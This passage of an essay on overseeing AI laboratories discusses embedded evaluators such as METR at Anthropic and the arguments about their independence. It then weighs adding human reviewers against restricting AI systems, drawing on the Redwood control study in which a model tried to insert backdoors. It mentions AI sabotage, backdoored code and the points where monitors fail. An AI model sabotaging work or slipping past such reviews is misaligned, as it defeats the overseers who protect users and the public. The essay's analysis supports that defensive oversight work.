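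The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Pollution is also far easier to measure than a model's hidden intentions. Even so, the large effect suggests that who pays reviewers can matter more than how many there are.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator has roughly the access of an employee but works for another organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to accepting such evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Outsiders otherwise depend on what a company decides to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that in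 Anthropic's own long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The arrangement began with METR in October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and METR can then say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, including that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

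In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The review would have been worth much less if it had only repeated Anthropic's judgement.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence other experts can't check METR's reasoning, and readers have to trust six people who have seen it. Both assessments were also about how fast AI is speeding up research and the resulting risk, so they don't show how well embedded evaluators would catch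 a particular act of sabotage.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has depends on Anthropic's continued permission. METR's ties to AI companies are also close enough that an accountant in its position might have to decline the audit. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that some of those employees share.

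These are good objections to relying on METR alone, but they don't show that it adds nothing. An evaluator who can publish disagreement has some influence even without legal power, and would probably have much less to report without employee-like access. Gyges is right about capacity, since six people can read only a tiny fraction of the millions of records that Anthropic's scan flagged. Their time is probably best spent testing whether the company's filters work.

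Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators place supervisors inside some banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, but even that isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had identified problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Because they had already found much of what was wrong, adding more supervisors might only have produced more findings.

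*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators and auditing among its five proposed principles for legislation. A law could give evaluators a right of access that a company can't withdraw, which would answer part of Gyges's criticism. Apollo Research also supports embedded evaluators, although it has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to become one. It is right, in particular, that tests of a finished model can't catch problems that occurred earlier in development.

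### More people, or tighter limits?

A laboratory with a fixed budget must either hire more reviewers or employ fewer with better tools and restrict what its AI systems may do without permission.

Human reviewers are worth adding because they have caught things the tools did not. Bowman identified two saboteurs after the automated auditor's averaging had obscured the evidence against them, and Demir recognised malware in a pull request that no system had blocked. People may also differ from one another more than copies of a model do. If a laboratory replaces most of its reviewers with one AI tool, it takes on that tool's blind spots, and an adversary built on a similar model may know what they are. Staff who understand the work can also refuse to approve it or tell a regulator about it.

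One reason to limit what an AI system can affect is that reviewers then have fewer changes to check closely. Suppose the system makes 10,000 changes and reviewers have 500 hours, or three minutes per change. If half an hour of reading gives a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, as in the earlier example, three minutes gives about 7%. Suppose also that restrictions make nine tenths of the changes harmless even if they are sabotaged, for instance by keeping them away from anything important. The same reviewers can then spend half an hour on each of the remaining 1,000, which raises their chance to 50%. Without the restrictions, reaching 50% would take ten times as many reviewers.

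Restrictions also protect against flaws that nobody recognises. An agent with no internet connection can't publish a package, however convincing its reasons are. In AISI's July test, by contrast, the outcome depended on whether somebody happened to be paying attention.

Tools can help reviewers direct their remaining attention. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had one model write programs and sometimes try to insert backdoors. A weaker, trusted model picked out the most suspicious programs for a small number of human audits. This worked considerably better than simpler approaches. But the researchers assumed that an auditor shown a backdoor would recognise it, and the experiments on code review suggest that people often don't.

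Limits that make a system wait for approval also reduce how much it gets done, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to loosen them. The example above depends on somebody correctly judging which nine tenths of the changes are harmless. And no restriction on access will stop a model from writing a subtly wrong line in a program it is supposed to write. Somebody still has to review that line, and one reviewer with different expertise and enough time is more likely to catch the error than several more who have neither.

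For most laboratories, the restrictions seem a better first step than adding reviewers, because they make each existing reviewer more effective. The case is weaker when the AI system's whole job is to write important code, because little is left to restrict. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches at equal cost, on the same work and against the same adversary, so the right balance is still largely a matter of judgement.
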